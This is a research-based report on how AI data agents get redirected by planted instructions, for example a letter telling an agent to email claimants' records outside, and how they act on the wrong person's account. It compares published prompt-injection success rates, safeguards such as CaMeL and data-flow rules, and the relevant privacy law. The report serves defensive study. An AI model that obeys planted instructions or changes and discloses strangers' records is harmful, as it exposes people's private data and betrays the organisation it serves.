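Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead when the tool listed or counted the second record, but went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs when it gave no hint of it. Zhao and colleagues show mathematically that a better model can't fix this, because an agent has no basis for behaving differently if a search gives the same result whether one record matches or two. An extra instruction to act only on what the user's words authorise made agents more cautious, but where the second record stayed hidden, they were about equally cautious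 whether or not it existed.

The researchers then tested agents in a simulated shop, using 87 tasks from tau-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. They gave each customer a namesake in the same zip code. The test's own lookup tool returns only the first match. When that was the namesake, 13 older agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. They revealed some of the namesake's details in 92% of conversations. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

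Zhao and colleagues compared four versions of the lookup tool. The table covers conversations in which the simulated customer could give a street address, and it averages the cases where the namesake came first with those where the namesake came second.

| What the lookup tool returns | Agent changed the wrong account | Agent revealed the namesake's details | Agent finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
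| The first match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer gives a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| *No namesake, for comparison* | | | 66.0% |

Returning every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but agents then read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and often repeated what they had read. Hiding part of each address cut those leaks but created a smaller one, because agents asked customers to choose between addresses and so named the other person's street in 64% of the conversations where this was possible. The street check avoided both harms because the tool itself compared the customer's answer with the records and gave the agent only the matching account.

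Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two zeros in the table follow from the design, so the main result is that the check did not reduce task completion. The check assumes an honest customer who knows the address. Anyone else who knows the address would also pass, so the tool does not replace a proper login. It also could not distinguish a father and son who share a name and a home, so the benefits office would do better to ask for a birth date.

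The study does not establish how often this happens outside the laboratory, because the researchers created every clash of names. They also examined 418 lookup tools that developers had published or that agent tests use. Of the published tools that limit how many results they return, about two in five do not indicate when there are more. Nearly all of these return at least ten records, though, so an agent would still see both records when two people share a name. Four tools clearly return only the first match, and three of those came from tests. The benefits office should still check its own software for the fault, since a survey like this would not include tools an office builds for itself.

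### Planted instructions in developers' own tests

Developers test their models against prompt injection before release and publish the results in a system card. These results improved greatly during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares the share of attacks that succeeded against that model and two earlier ones, as shown in the table.

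| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, one attempt | 12.0% | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Browsing the web, no added safeguards | 55.4% | 80.4% | 0.7% |
| Browsing the web, with safeguards | 4.1% | 7.4% | 0% |

The attack success rate for operating a computer fell to about a fortieth between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, released in April. The smallest figures are rough. Mythos Preview's 0.7% was one successful attack in 148 tests, and a model with a true rate of 1% could easily have none in that many tests.

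Later models seem to have kept most of this gain. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's June card, adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security firm.

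OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked directly through chat, but worked more often through tools and outside content. A data agent that reads claimants' letters is exposed to attacks through outside content.

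These figures go out of date quickly. In November, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), two versions newer than the Fable 5 in the June card, so all the percentages above describe models that Anthropic has since replaced.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of the few models that appear in both the academic tests and the system cards, and the success rates of attacks on it vary widely. Hijacks succeeded 21% of the time when it ran inside DB-GPT. In Anthropic's tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when it operated a computer, 55% when it browsed the web without safeguards and 4% when it browsed with safeguards. None of these figures can be treated as the model's overall prompt-injection rate, because the agent in each test had different tools, encountered the planted text in a different place and had different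 protections.

Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts failed. A company that quotes a rate for one attempt can look much safer than one that quotes a rate for 200, even if their models are equally robust.

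The growth from 17.8% to 78.6% also indicates that repeated attempts are not independent. If they were, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Evidently, every attempt failed in some test situations, while an early attempt succeeded in others. Sending the benefits office a hundred planted letters would improve an attacker's chances, but probably by less than if the attempts were independent.

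Tests also change from one system card to the next. Anthropic judged the improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in coding tests in February, while Opus 4.8 had 2.09% in the June comparison. The June test was probably harder, since it would be odd for Opus 4.8 to be worse than Opus 4.6 while its successors were improving.

Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a hijack, however small. A developer might count only attacks that achieved everything the attacker wanted, and would then report a lower rate from the same results. Developers also choose which tests of their own products to publish, and they have a reason to favour flattering ones. But they can hire skilled attackers and let them adapt their methods, which makes their tests harder than many academic ones.

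### Why a test rate is not a breach rate

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed once someone makes them. All of Wang and colleagues' 3,075 runs contained an attack, but most letters to the benefits office contain none. Suppose the office's agent follows 0.4% of planted instructions. If nobody plants any, the office loses no records this way. If someone sends 500 varied letters with planted instructions, about two might succeed, and whether records leave the office would still depend on what the agent can read and whether it can send anything out.

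Test attacks also differ from the ones that criminals use. Google searched public web pages for planted instructions and found mostly crude ones, which would probably be much less effective than the attacks in a system card. Tests may therefore overstate the danger from today's ordinary attackers. They may also understate the danger from a skilled attacker who studies one organisation's agent for weeks, because Wang and colleagues' attacks did not adapt and the developers' tests do not use that organisation's data or software.

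Accidental failures are closer to what a test measures, because they need no attacker. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers asked the agent to change 1,000 records a day, and one in 500 belonged to a claimant whose namesake the lookup tool could hide. At the 12.9% rate that Zhao and colleagues measured for the tool that returns only the first match, the agent would change the wrong person's record about once every four days. An office can estimate the number of hidden namesakes from its own records, but it has no comparable way to count the people who might send it a planted letter.

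## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

In tests, safeguards work best when ordinary software enforces them outside the language model, but their main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, a design that keeps planted text from steering an agent, in three sets of tests by other teams, but its agents finished only 0% to 38% of their ordinary tasks. Filters and written instructions generally disrupt less work, but most of them either let many attacks through or still block too much legitimate work.

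Safeguards can limit five things: the data an organisation holds, what an account can reach, what an agent may ask, where results may go, and how long misuse goes unnoticed. A single request at the hypothetical benefits office would involve all five. A caseworker asks the agent which of their clients wrote this week to report a change of income, and tells it to email each one an acknowledgement. Twelve clients did write, but a thirteenth letter, filed under a real client's name, contains a planted instruction to email claimants' records to an outside address.

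### Holding less data

For this request the agent needs the clients' names, contact details and letters, but not their bank accounts or medical notes. If the office gives the agent a copy of the claims table without those columns, an attacker can't use the planted sentence to extract them, even if the model follows it. An intruder who steals the agent's login can't get them either. The letters can still reveal sensitive information, because claimants write about their illnesses and debts in them.

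Exposing less data can help an agent do its work. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated shop, agents finished more tasks when the lookup tool hid part of each address. But Lahjouji and Colaco warn that redaction strong enough to protect people can also keep the agent from finishing its task. They also found no safeguard that deletes data an agent has already written to its memory or to a search index, so the agent might still have a note about an old claim after the office deletes it.

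### Limiting what an account can reach

With delegated access and a row-level rule, an agent following the planted sentence could reach the records of at most the caseworker's 300 clients, instead of all 2 million claimants. The rule may also improve answers. In Ahmed's small test, the agent with checks outside the model got the right outcome, which was sometimes a refusal, on 95% of questions, versus 43% for the agent without them. The agent without checks gave eight confident wrong answers, while the other gave none.

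Short-lived credentials protect against someone who copies a key and uses it later. The tokens stolen from Drift may have worked for months, whereas a key that expired an hour after the caseworker's request would soon have been useless. But early expiry doesn't stop the planted letter, because the agent acts on it within minutes, while its key is still valid. An intruder who remains inside a supplier's systems could also collect new keys as the system issues them. AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the two tests that supply most of the figures below, cover planted text but not stolen keys. The argument for short-lived keys therefore relies on cases like Drift, not on a measured reduction in thefts.

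### Restricting what the agent may ask

The strictest approach is to let the agent only choose from queries that the office has written and checked in advance, and fill in blanks such as the caseworker's name and a range of dates. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). If the results go straight to the caseworker's screen and never back to the model, no text in the store can influence the agent.

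For the income request, the agent would pick the query that lists this week's letters from the caseworker's clients. It wouldn't read the letters, so it couldn't tell which ones report a change of income. The caseworker would have to find those and send the acknowledgements by hand. The planted sentence wouldn't affect the agent, but the agent would do little of the work.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, object that restricting agents to approved queries forces developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a serious problem for analysts, whose questions change daily, but less so for caseworkers, who probably ask the same few things. The office could write its list of approved queries from a month of caseworkers' real questions.

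Approved queries can also prevent most cumulative disclosure if they return only fixed totals, such as one for each district. If a query let an agent choose which households to leave out, the agent could subtract one total from another to work out a single household's data.

A looser design lets the model write any query, and the code that analyses the results, but never shows it the rows that come back. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for agents that answer questions from SQL databases, and advise running the code in a sandbox. Text planted in the database can't reach the model, but the agent can no longer check its own work. If a faulty filter returns no rows, the agent won't notice the error and the caseworker will see a result of zero.

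Tests of a related safeguard, the tool filter, show how much an overly narrow interface can reduce the work an agent completes. A tool filter has the model choose which tools a task needs before it reads any outside text, then switches off the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested one on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents do office work while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. With no defence, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 87% of its tasks. With the tool filter, no attack succeeded, but the agent finished only 25% of its tasks. A well-chosen list of queries should prevent fewer tasks from being finished, since the office can keep adding to it.

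**Query limits.** Neither AgentDojo nor AgentDyn tests query limits, so the main support for them is what Equifax officials concluded in hindsight. For an agent, it makes more sense to limit records than queries, because a single query can return everything the login is allowed to read. If the agent could fetch the details of at most 50 clients per request, the planted sentence would expose 50 people instead of 300. Neither kind of limit does much to prevent cumulative disclosure, because two queries were enough to work out one household's benefit.

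### Data-flow rules inside the database

Permissions decide which records a login may read, but not what someone may do with the records afterwards. A permission can't express a rule such as "use incomes to compute totals but never release a single one". Data-flow control adds rules of this kind to the database. In FlowGuard, the version that Summers and colleagues built, an administrator attaches a rule to a table, and software rewrites every query that uses the table so that the query checks the rule as it runs. One of their rules keeps small groups out of public reports. Applied to a question about average income by street, it would work like this:

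1. The agent writes an ordinary query for the average on each street.
2. The software adds a hidden count of the different households behind each average.
3. It looks up the role of the person asking.
4. If that person is a member of the public and a street has fewer than three households, the software removes that street and returns the others.

The agent can write the query however it likes and can't skip the rule.

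*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a later system, Passant, that also accepts rules about what a query writes. The income request needs a rule of this kind. Suppose the agent sends email by adding rows to a table of outgoing messages. The office could require that the address in each row come from the claim record of the client the message is about. The twelve real acknowledgements would pass, but the database would drop the row with the outsider's address because it matches no claim record.

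The checks take almost no time. On a standard set of business queries, FlowGuard added almost nothing to the running time of most queries, while methods that first record where every result came from were at least ten times slower. Passant added roughly no time on average across five database products, though one type of query slowed noticeably because the software had to restructure it. *Data Flow Control* (2026), a post from DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind both systems, gives the example of a query that went from 100 milliseconds to 100.11.

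DAPLab also tested whether a language model could do the checking instead. It gave two leading models a tax rule, a query and the query's results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. In each setting, five of the ten queries did. The best accuracy was 50%, and GPT-5.5 reached it by rejecting every query. The test is very small, and DAPLab wants people to adopt its own system. Summers also reports that GPT-5.2 correctly judged all of 1,000 updates against a simple rule about the order of steps, though it took about a hundred times as long as the database did. A model may be adequate when the query itself shows the violation, but poor when the violation depends on the data behind the query.

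The largest gap is that the rules cover one query at a time, so the two street totals that exposed one household's benefit would both pass. Both papers leave sequences of queries to future work. Someone also has to write the rules, and they don't apply to letters in a folder outside the database. FlowGuard has a rule against planted text, which drops every record that nobody has checked. That would suit a question about incomes, but the income request needs the unchecked letters.

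### Keeping letters from steering the agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their design patterns on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The simplest pattern that still lets the agent read letters has it fix its list of actions beforehand. An instruction planted in a letter then can't add an action, but it can still change the content of a planned one, such as the body of an email.

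CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further by using two models. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its parts. The income request would go through them as follows:

1. A planning model sees the caseworker's request and none of the letters. It writes a short program that fetches the week's letters, asks of each whether it reports a change of income, looks up the client's address in the claims table and sends the standard acknowledgement.
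2. Ordinary software runs the program and hands each letter to a second model. That model has no tools, and the program accepts only a yes or no from it.
3. The software labels every value with its source and with who may see it. The labels stay attached when the program combines values.
4. Before each email, the software checks the labels against the office's policy. An address from the claims table passes, and one that came from a letter does not.

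The planted sentence reaches only the second model. At worst it produces a wrong yes or no about its own letter.

**What CaMeL blocked.** In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and measured the effects of planning first and of the labels separately. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool that the task's plan would never use, so planning first was almost always enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the plan already included the tool the attacker needed, such as one for making payments. Against one model, 138 of 141 attacks of this second kind succeeded with the label checks off, and none succeeded with them on. The income request is also of the second kind, because its plan includes sending email.

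The label checks cut the share of tasks that CaMeL finished to 37.5%, about half of what it managed without them. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL finished 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, finished 59 tasks and let four attacks through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test of 60 tasks, and CaMeL finished none of them with any of four models. Every AgentDyn task makes the agent change its plan partway through, for example when a checkout page requires a code that has just arrived by email. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do this. A caseworker's routine requests are probably closer to AgentDojo, while an open question such as why benefits fell on one street is closer to AgentDyn.

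Tasks fail partly because the labels spread. Microsoft's *Information flow control* explains that a system cautiously labels anything derived from labelled data. Any word a model reads might influence any word it writes, so once a model has read one untrusted letter, the system has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) calls this "taint explosion" and proposes measuring how strongly each piece of input affected the output.

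Garby and colleagues built an agent that can declare, before it reads anything, that it will trust a particular value. It finished about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and 2 of 1,296 attacked runs failed. Both failures came from the same pairing of task and attack. The user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't prevent this, because the user did want the agent to follow the file. The benefits office has the same problem whenever it receives a letter reporting a claimant's new bank account, because a forged letter looks like a real one and the office can only tell them apart by checking with the claimant.

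Some newer work checks whole sequences of steps. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which turns a CaMeL plan into a model that software can check before any tool runs. The check could reject a plan that sends an email before the caseworker has approved it.

On the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). If an ordinary question cost two cents, 800 questions a day would cost about $45 instead of $16, which is small next to the cost of the unfinished tasks. *Kairos* (2026), in which fixed rules decide most cases and a model judges only the rest, uses 18% more tokens in normal use and 34% more under attack. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 computer-use tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with Fides, a label-tracking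 design from Microsoft researchers, though these totals allow up to five attempts at each task.

### Correcting the agent instead of stopping it

Much of the lost work may come from what happens after an action is blocked. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends data-flow rules from database queries to an agent's other tools. Its software treats each action as a row that the agent proposes to add to a table, and checks where the values came from. If the income agent tried to email an outside address, the software would block the message, tell the agent which rule it broke and direct it to the claims table as the permitted source of addresses.

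All three responses to a violation tested on AgentDyn kept attacks close to zero. Compared with no defence, ending the task at the first violation cut task success by 36.2%, and a generic warning cut it by 10.5%. A specific message raised it by 6.5%, because it also helped the agent recover from its own mistakes. With that message, the agent finished 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Each of the nine other defences tested either let many attacks through or finished few tasks.

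This is the best combination of safety and usefulness in any of these tests, but the conditions favoured it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules for each task from worked examples that the researchers had corrected by hand, and a benefits office would not make such corrections for every question. AgentDyn also puts the planted instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so rules about sources can't separate them. For those cases the researchers used a model as a filter to judge whether a text contained instructions, and an attacker may find wording that fools it. The rules can also be too strict. One model, Kimi K2.5, finished fewer AgentDojo tasks with them than without.

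### Filters and instructions in the prompt

The least demanding defences act on the text the model reads. The table shows Li and colleagues' results on AgentDyn for agents running GPT-4o. The last four rows show stricter designs for comparison.

| Defence | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 63% | 56% | 31% |
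| Mark outside text with special characters | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool filter | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent (rules on each tool) | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT (a plan that a model may revise) | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repeating the request and marking outside text had almost no drawbacks, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. Two of the filters stopped nearly every attack but also blocked nearly all the work, because they could not tell planted instructions from the harmless ones in ordinary web pages and emails, such as a request to log in first. Claimants' letters are full of harmless instructions ("please change my address"), so a filter like this would remove text the office needs to read. PromptGuard 2 had a different flaw, which was that it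 discarded the whole document when it detected an attack, including the information the agent needed.

Meta's SecAlign, a model retrained to resist planted text, did better than most of these. It finished 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. Anthropic's safeguards for web browsing also did well in the company's own tests.

A safeguard that stops every attack in one test may let some through in another. In *The Same Zero*, a prompt with stronger security instructions stopped every attack in the paper's own test but let 1.9% through on AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 4.3% with no defence. A check on each tool call let only 0.5% through, but it had a gap because its list of fields to inspect included "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool names the field "recipients". Hand-written rules will often contain mistakes like this.

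Research in 2025 found that many such defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. Most tests since then have not let attackers adapt. AgentDyn and *Environment Steering* used one fixed style of attack, and *The Same Zero* used four. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, whose training data probably included this wording. Anthropic lets its testers adapt, but their low success rates measure a model's resistance and are weak evidence about a filter a customer might buy.

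### Asking a person to approve

Before the agent sends anything, the caseworker could review and approve the list of recipients. An unknown address would be easy to spot among twelve clients' names, especially if the list showed where each address came from.

Approval works less well when the harm is in the content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful user may miss data hidden in a message as invisible characters. They also warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and they consider it impractical to require approval for every step a database agent takes. A caseworker who approves ten emails a day sees about 2,500 a year, nearly all of them harmless, and will probably stop reading them closely. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, suggest three tiers of approval. The agent would read ordinary data without asking, ask for quick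 confirmation before changing the user's own files, and need stronger approval for anything irreversible or externally visible.

The evidence is still weakest on how well people review an agent's requests for approval. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured how much work an agent could finish when it had to ask for approval, but it used a program as the approver. Its results therefore don't show how often a busy person who had already reviewed a dozen emails would approve one that should be blocked.

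### Noticing misuse

Logs determine what an organisation can find out after a theft, as Equifax and OPM discovered. Lahjouji and Colaco note that logs don't stop the theft itself. For the income request, a useful log would link the caseworker's name to the question, the letters the agent read, the queries it ran and the emails it sent. An investigator could then trace the outside address back to the thirteenth letter.

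To avoid creating a second store of sensitive letters, the office could record each letter's reference number instead of its text and keep the letters unaltered. It could also set an alert for any email to an address that isn't in the claims table. The agent tests above don't measure how quickly such monitoring catches an agent, and SSA's late discovery of the Cloudflare sharing is a reason not to rely on it.

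### What each safeguard leaves open

In the table, "limits" means that a safeguard reduces the damage without preventing the attack. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above and assume that the office has set up each safeguard correctly.

| Safeguard | Intruder's agent | Redirected agent | Agent with too much access | Cumulative disclosure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
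| Holding less data | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Data the office still needs, and free text in letters |
| Delegated access with row-level rules | Limits, if the thief has one caseworker's login | Limits | Prevents most of it | No | The caseworker's own 300 clients |
| Short-lived keys | Limits | No | No | No | Theft and use within the key's lifetime |
| Approved queries | Limits, if the login allows nothing else | Prevents, if the model never sees results | Limits | Prevents most of it, if the groups are fixed | Questions nobody foresaw, and changes between weeks |
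| Query and record limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Little effect | Small, well-chosen queries |
| Data-flow rules in the database | Limits | Limits | Limits | One query at a time only | Sequences of queries, and files outside the database |
| CaMeL and similar designs | No | Prevents most of it | Limits | No | Forged documents the user wants obeyed, and many unfinished tasks |
| Filters and prompt instructions | No | Limits, unreliably | Limits, unreliably | No | Attackers who adapt |
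| Human approval | No | Limits | Limits | No | Tired approvers, and data hidden in a message |
| Logging and alerts | Detects, perhaps late | Detects, if the log covers what the agent read | Detects, if someone looks | Detects, if it keeps each person's history | The harm done before anyone notices |

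## What do law and standards require before an agent is let in?

In the European Union, an organisation needs a lawful purpose for each use of personal data, must limit an agent to the data that purpose requires, and often has to assess the risks in writing before it starts. US law is patchier. Federal agencies follow the Privacy Act of 1974, which has broad exceptions, and companies mostly have to follow state laws such as California's. Few of these rules mention AI agents, and the standards written for agents are voluntary and unfinished.

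### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018 and binds both public offices and companies. It covers any use of personal data, whether by a person or a program, so an organisation that connects an agent to its store is not exempt.

The GDPR's rule of purpose limitation is the main legal obstacle to pooling data. An organisation must state why it is collecting data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Suppose a benefits office in the EU collected medical notes to decide disability claims. If it now wants its agent to search those notes for signs of housing fraud, it has to show that the new use is compatible with the old one, get the claimants' consent, or rely on a law that authorises the search. Consent carries little legal weight when the person depends on the benefit, so a government will usually want a law. Because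 a parliament can pass one, purpose limitation restricts pooling but does not ban it.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means collecting, keeping and exposing no more personal data than necessary for a stated purpose. An office would struggle to justify giving an agent access to 2 million records to answer questions about 300 clients.

The duty to keep data secure is looser. An organisation must take measures that suit the risk, and the regulation gives encryption and regular testing as examples without requiring any particular measure. A regulator could find that an organisation without row-level security had failed in this duty, but the organisation might learn this only after a breach.

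The data protection impact assessment is the closest thing to a check before an agent goes live. An organisation must write one before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data, so the benefits office would need one. If the assessment shows a high risk that the office can't reduce, the office must consult the regulator before going ahead, but otherwise nobody outside the office has to read the assessment.

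Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. A law, a contract or explicit consent can justify an exception, with safeguards. It can be hard to tell what counts as a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the benefits office's fraud score might count as a decision if caseworkers nearly always followed it.

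After a breach, an organisation has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must tell them too. The definition of a breach covers accidental disclosure and unauthorised changes as well as theft. If the benefits agent shows a caseworker the file of someone in another district who has the same name as the claimant, the office may have a breach to report even though nobody attacked it.

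### How Spain's regulator applies the GDPR to agents

Regulators have begun to explain what these duties mean for agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published an analysis first, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Spain's agency, the AEPD, followed with a 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which the law firm Alston & Bird dates to 18 February 2026. The guide advises organisations on the law without adding to it, because it is not an enforcement ruling, as PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026) points out.

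The AEPD suggests that an organisation first imagine people doing the AI agent's work, and then look at what the agent changes, because the questions about purpose, minimisation and lawful basis are the same either way. For example, an employer faces those questions whether it has an office assistant book an employee's trip, hires a travel agency, or sets up an agent that notices the trip in the employee's calendar.

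An agent may send data to more companies, read about more people, keep data longer or use it for new purposes. If an outside AI service receives personal data to carry out a task for the office, the office needs a contract governing how the service handles that data. Retraining the service's own model on the data would be a separate purpose. The AEPD wants organisations to review any impact assessment they already have, but does not require one for every agent. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent will often change how an organisation processes data, so the organisation has to reassess its compliance.

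The AEPD illustrates minimisation with an agent that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list and read everyone's name, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee. The benefits agent has the same choice between asking the database for a count and fetching all 312 records to count them itself. The AEPD also applies minimisation to each step of a task. Checking an email's grammar does not require the recipient's name, while sending the email requires the name but no analysis of the message.

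The AEPD recommends the Rule of 2, which security engineers first developed for web browsers, as a minimum safeguard. Under this rule, an organisation should not let an agent do more than two of the following without human supervision: process unverified text, access sensitive information, and act automatically.

This rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the AEPD counts any automatic action, including a change to the agent's own memory, where Willison counts only communication with outsiders. The rule therefore also covers an agent that can change bank details but can't send data out. The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point. An agent could satisfy it and still break the GDPR, for example by using out-of-date records.

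According to the AEPD, the person reviewing a decision needs the authority to change it, suitable training, independence from pressure, and enough information and time for each case. A caseworker who clicks through dozens of recommendations in a morning probably isn't spending enough time on each, so Article 22 might apply even though a person approved every one.

Full logs can become a second store of sensitive data. To avoid this, the AEPD advises keeping detailed logs for each activity, with expiry dates, and storing almost no content in shared components such as the language model. The office could then trace a planted letter without leaving details of claimants' illnesses in a log that covers every department.

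The AEPD also comes close to addressing cumulative disclosure. It warns that someone could reconstruct private information from partial outputs, and recommends checking how queries relate to one another and watching patterns over long periods. This is sound advice, but Denning and Schlorer's account of the "audit expert" suggests that it is hard to follow on a large store.

### The AI Act's later deadlines

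The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk, such as judging who is eligible for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life or health insurance. The company that builds such a system must manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and protect the system against manipulation. The organisation that uses it must assign trained people to oversee it and generally keep its logs for at least six months. A public body must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

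Whether a data agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for. An agent that counts overdue claims probably would not be. An agent that recommends which claimants are eligible probably would, because the exemption for minor preparatory work does not cover systems that profile people.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and credit. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the December 2027 date, an EU benefits office could use an agent to assess eligibility without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though the GDPR already applies.

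### The US statutes

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing their records about a person without that person's written consent, subject to a dozen exceptions. One lets an agency's own employees see records that they need for their duties. Another allows any "routine use" that is compatible with the purpose of collection and that the agency has announced in a public notice. An agency can widen this exception by publishing a new notice. The Act also requires agencies to keep only relevant and necessary information and to protect it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to conduct a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy a system that handles identifiable information about the public.

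By the 1980s, agencies were comparing databases to find people who drew benefits they weren't entitled to. Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act. Before two agencies compare records by computer to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover overpayments, they must sign an agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved and when the agencies will destroy them. A board inside each federal agency approves the agreement, which lasts up to 18 months and may be extended once for a year.

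The 1988 Act also generally bars an agency from cutting a benefit because of a match alone. The agency must first verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding, usually 30 days. This partly addresses Schneier's concern about spreading errors, since a claimant wrongly listed as dead can reply before the payments stop.

The matching rules do not cover statistics without personal identifiers, investigations of specific named people, or most comparisons an agency makes using only its own records. In 2016, Congress also exempted inspectors general, who look for fraud inside agencies.

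### The order against silos and the lawsuits

On March 20, 2025, two months after he created DOGE, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agency "full and prompt access" to unclassified records, and to authorise sharing and consolidating those records within and between agencies. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw guidance that hindered this sharing. The order also sought unfettered access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held by outside companies.

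An executive order can't repeal a statute, and this one instructs agencies to act consistently with the law, so the Privacy Act and the matching rules still apply. But an order can make officials more willing to use the exceptions, for instance by writing broader notices of routine use.

Several lawsuits have tested how far the Privacy Act restrains this kind of access. Five professional organisations and six individuals challenged DOGE's access to data at the Education Department, OPM and the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order that had blocked the access. In his dissent, Judge Robert King called the access "unprecedented, and apparently unnecessary" (Education Week, 2025).

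Two parts of that ruling would have made such cases very hard to win. The judges reasoned that a plaintiff who must win on five separate issues, with a 75% chance on each, has a poor chance overall (about 24%). They also thought the plaintiffs probably had no real injury, partly because each person's data was one row among millions.

The full Fourth Circuit rejected both arguments in April 2026, in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. The judges imagined a psychiatrist who gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. They reasoned that the patient has suffered a real harm even if the janitor tells nobody, and that the harm is no smaller when someone does this to millions of people. This reasoning could matter for agents because it treats access by the wrong reader as the injury, even without later misuse.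 But it may not apply to software, because the court was drawing on an old legal wrong, intrusion upon seclusion, which requires an intentional act that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A court might doubt that a program scanning a table commits such an act.

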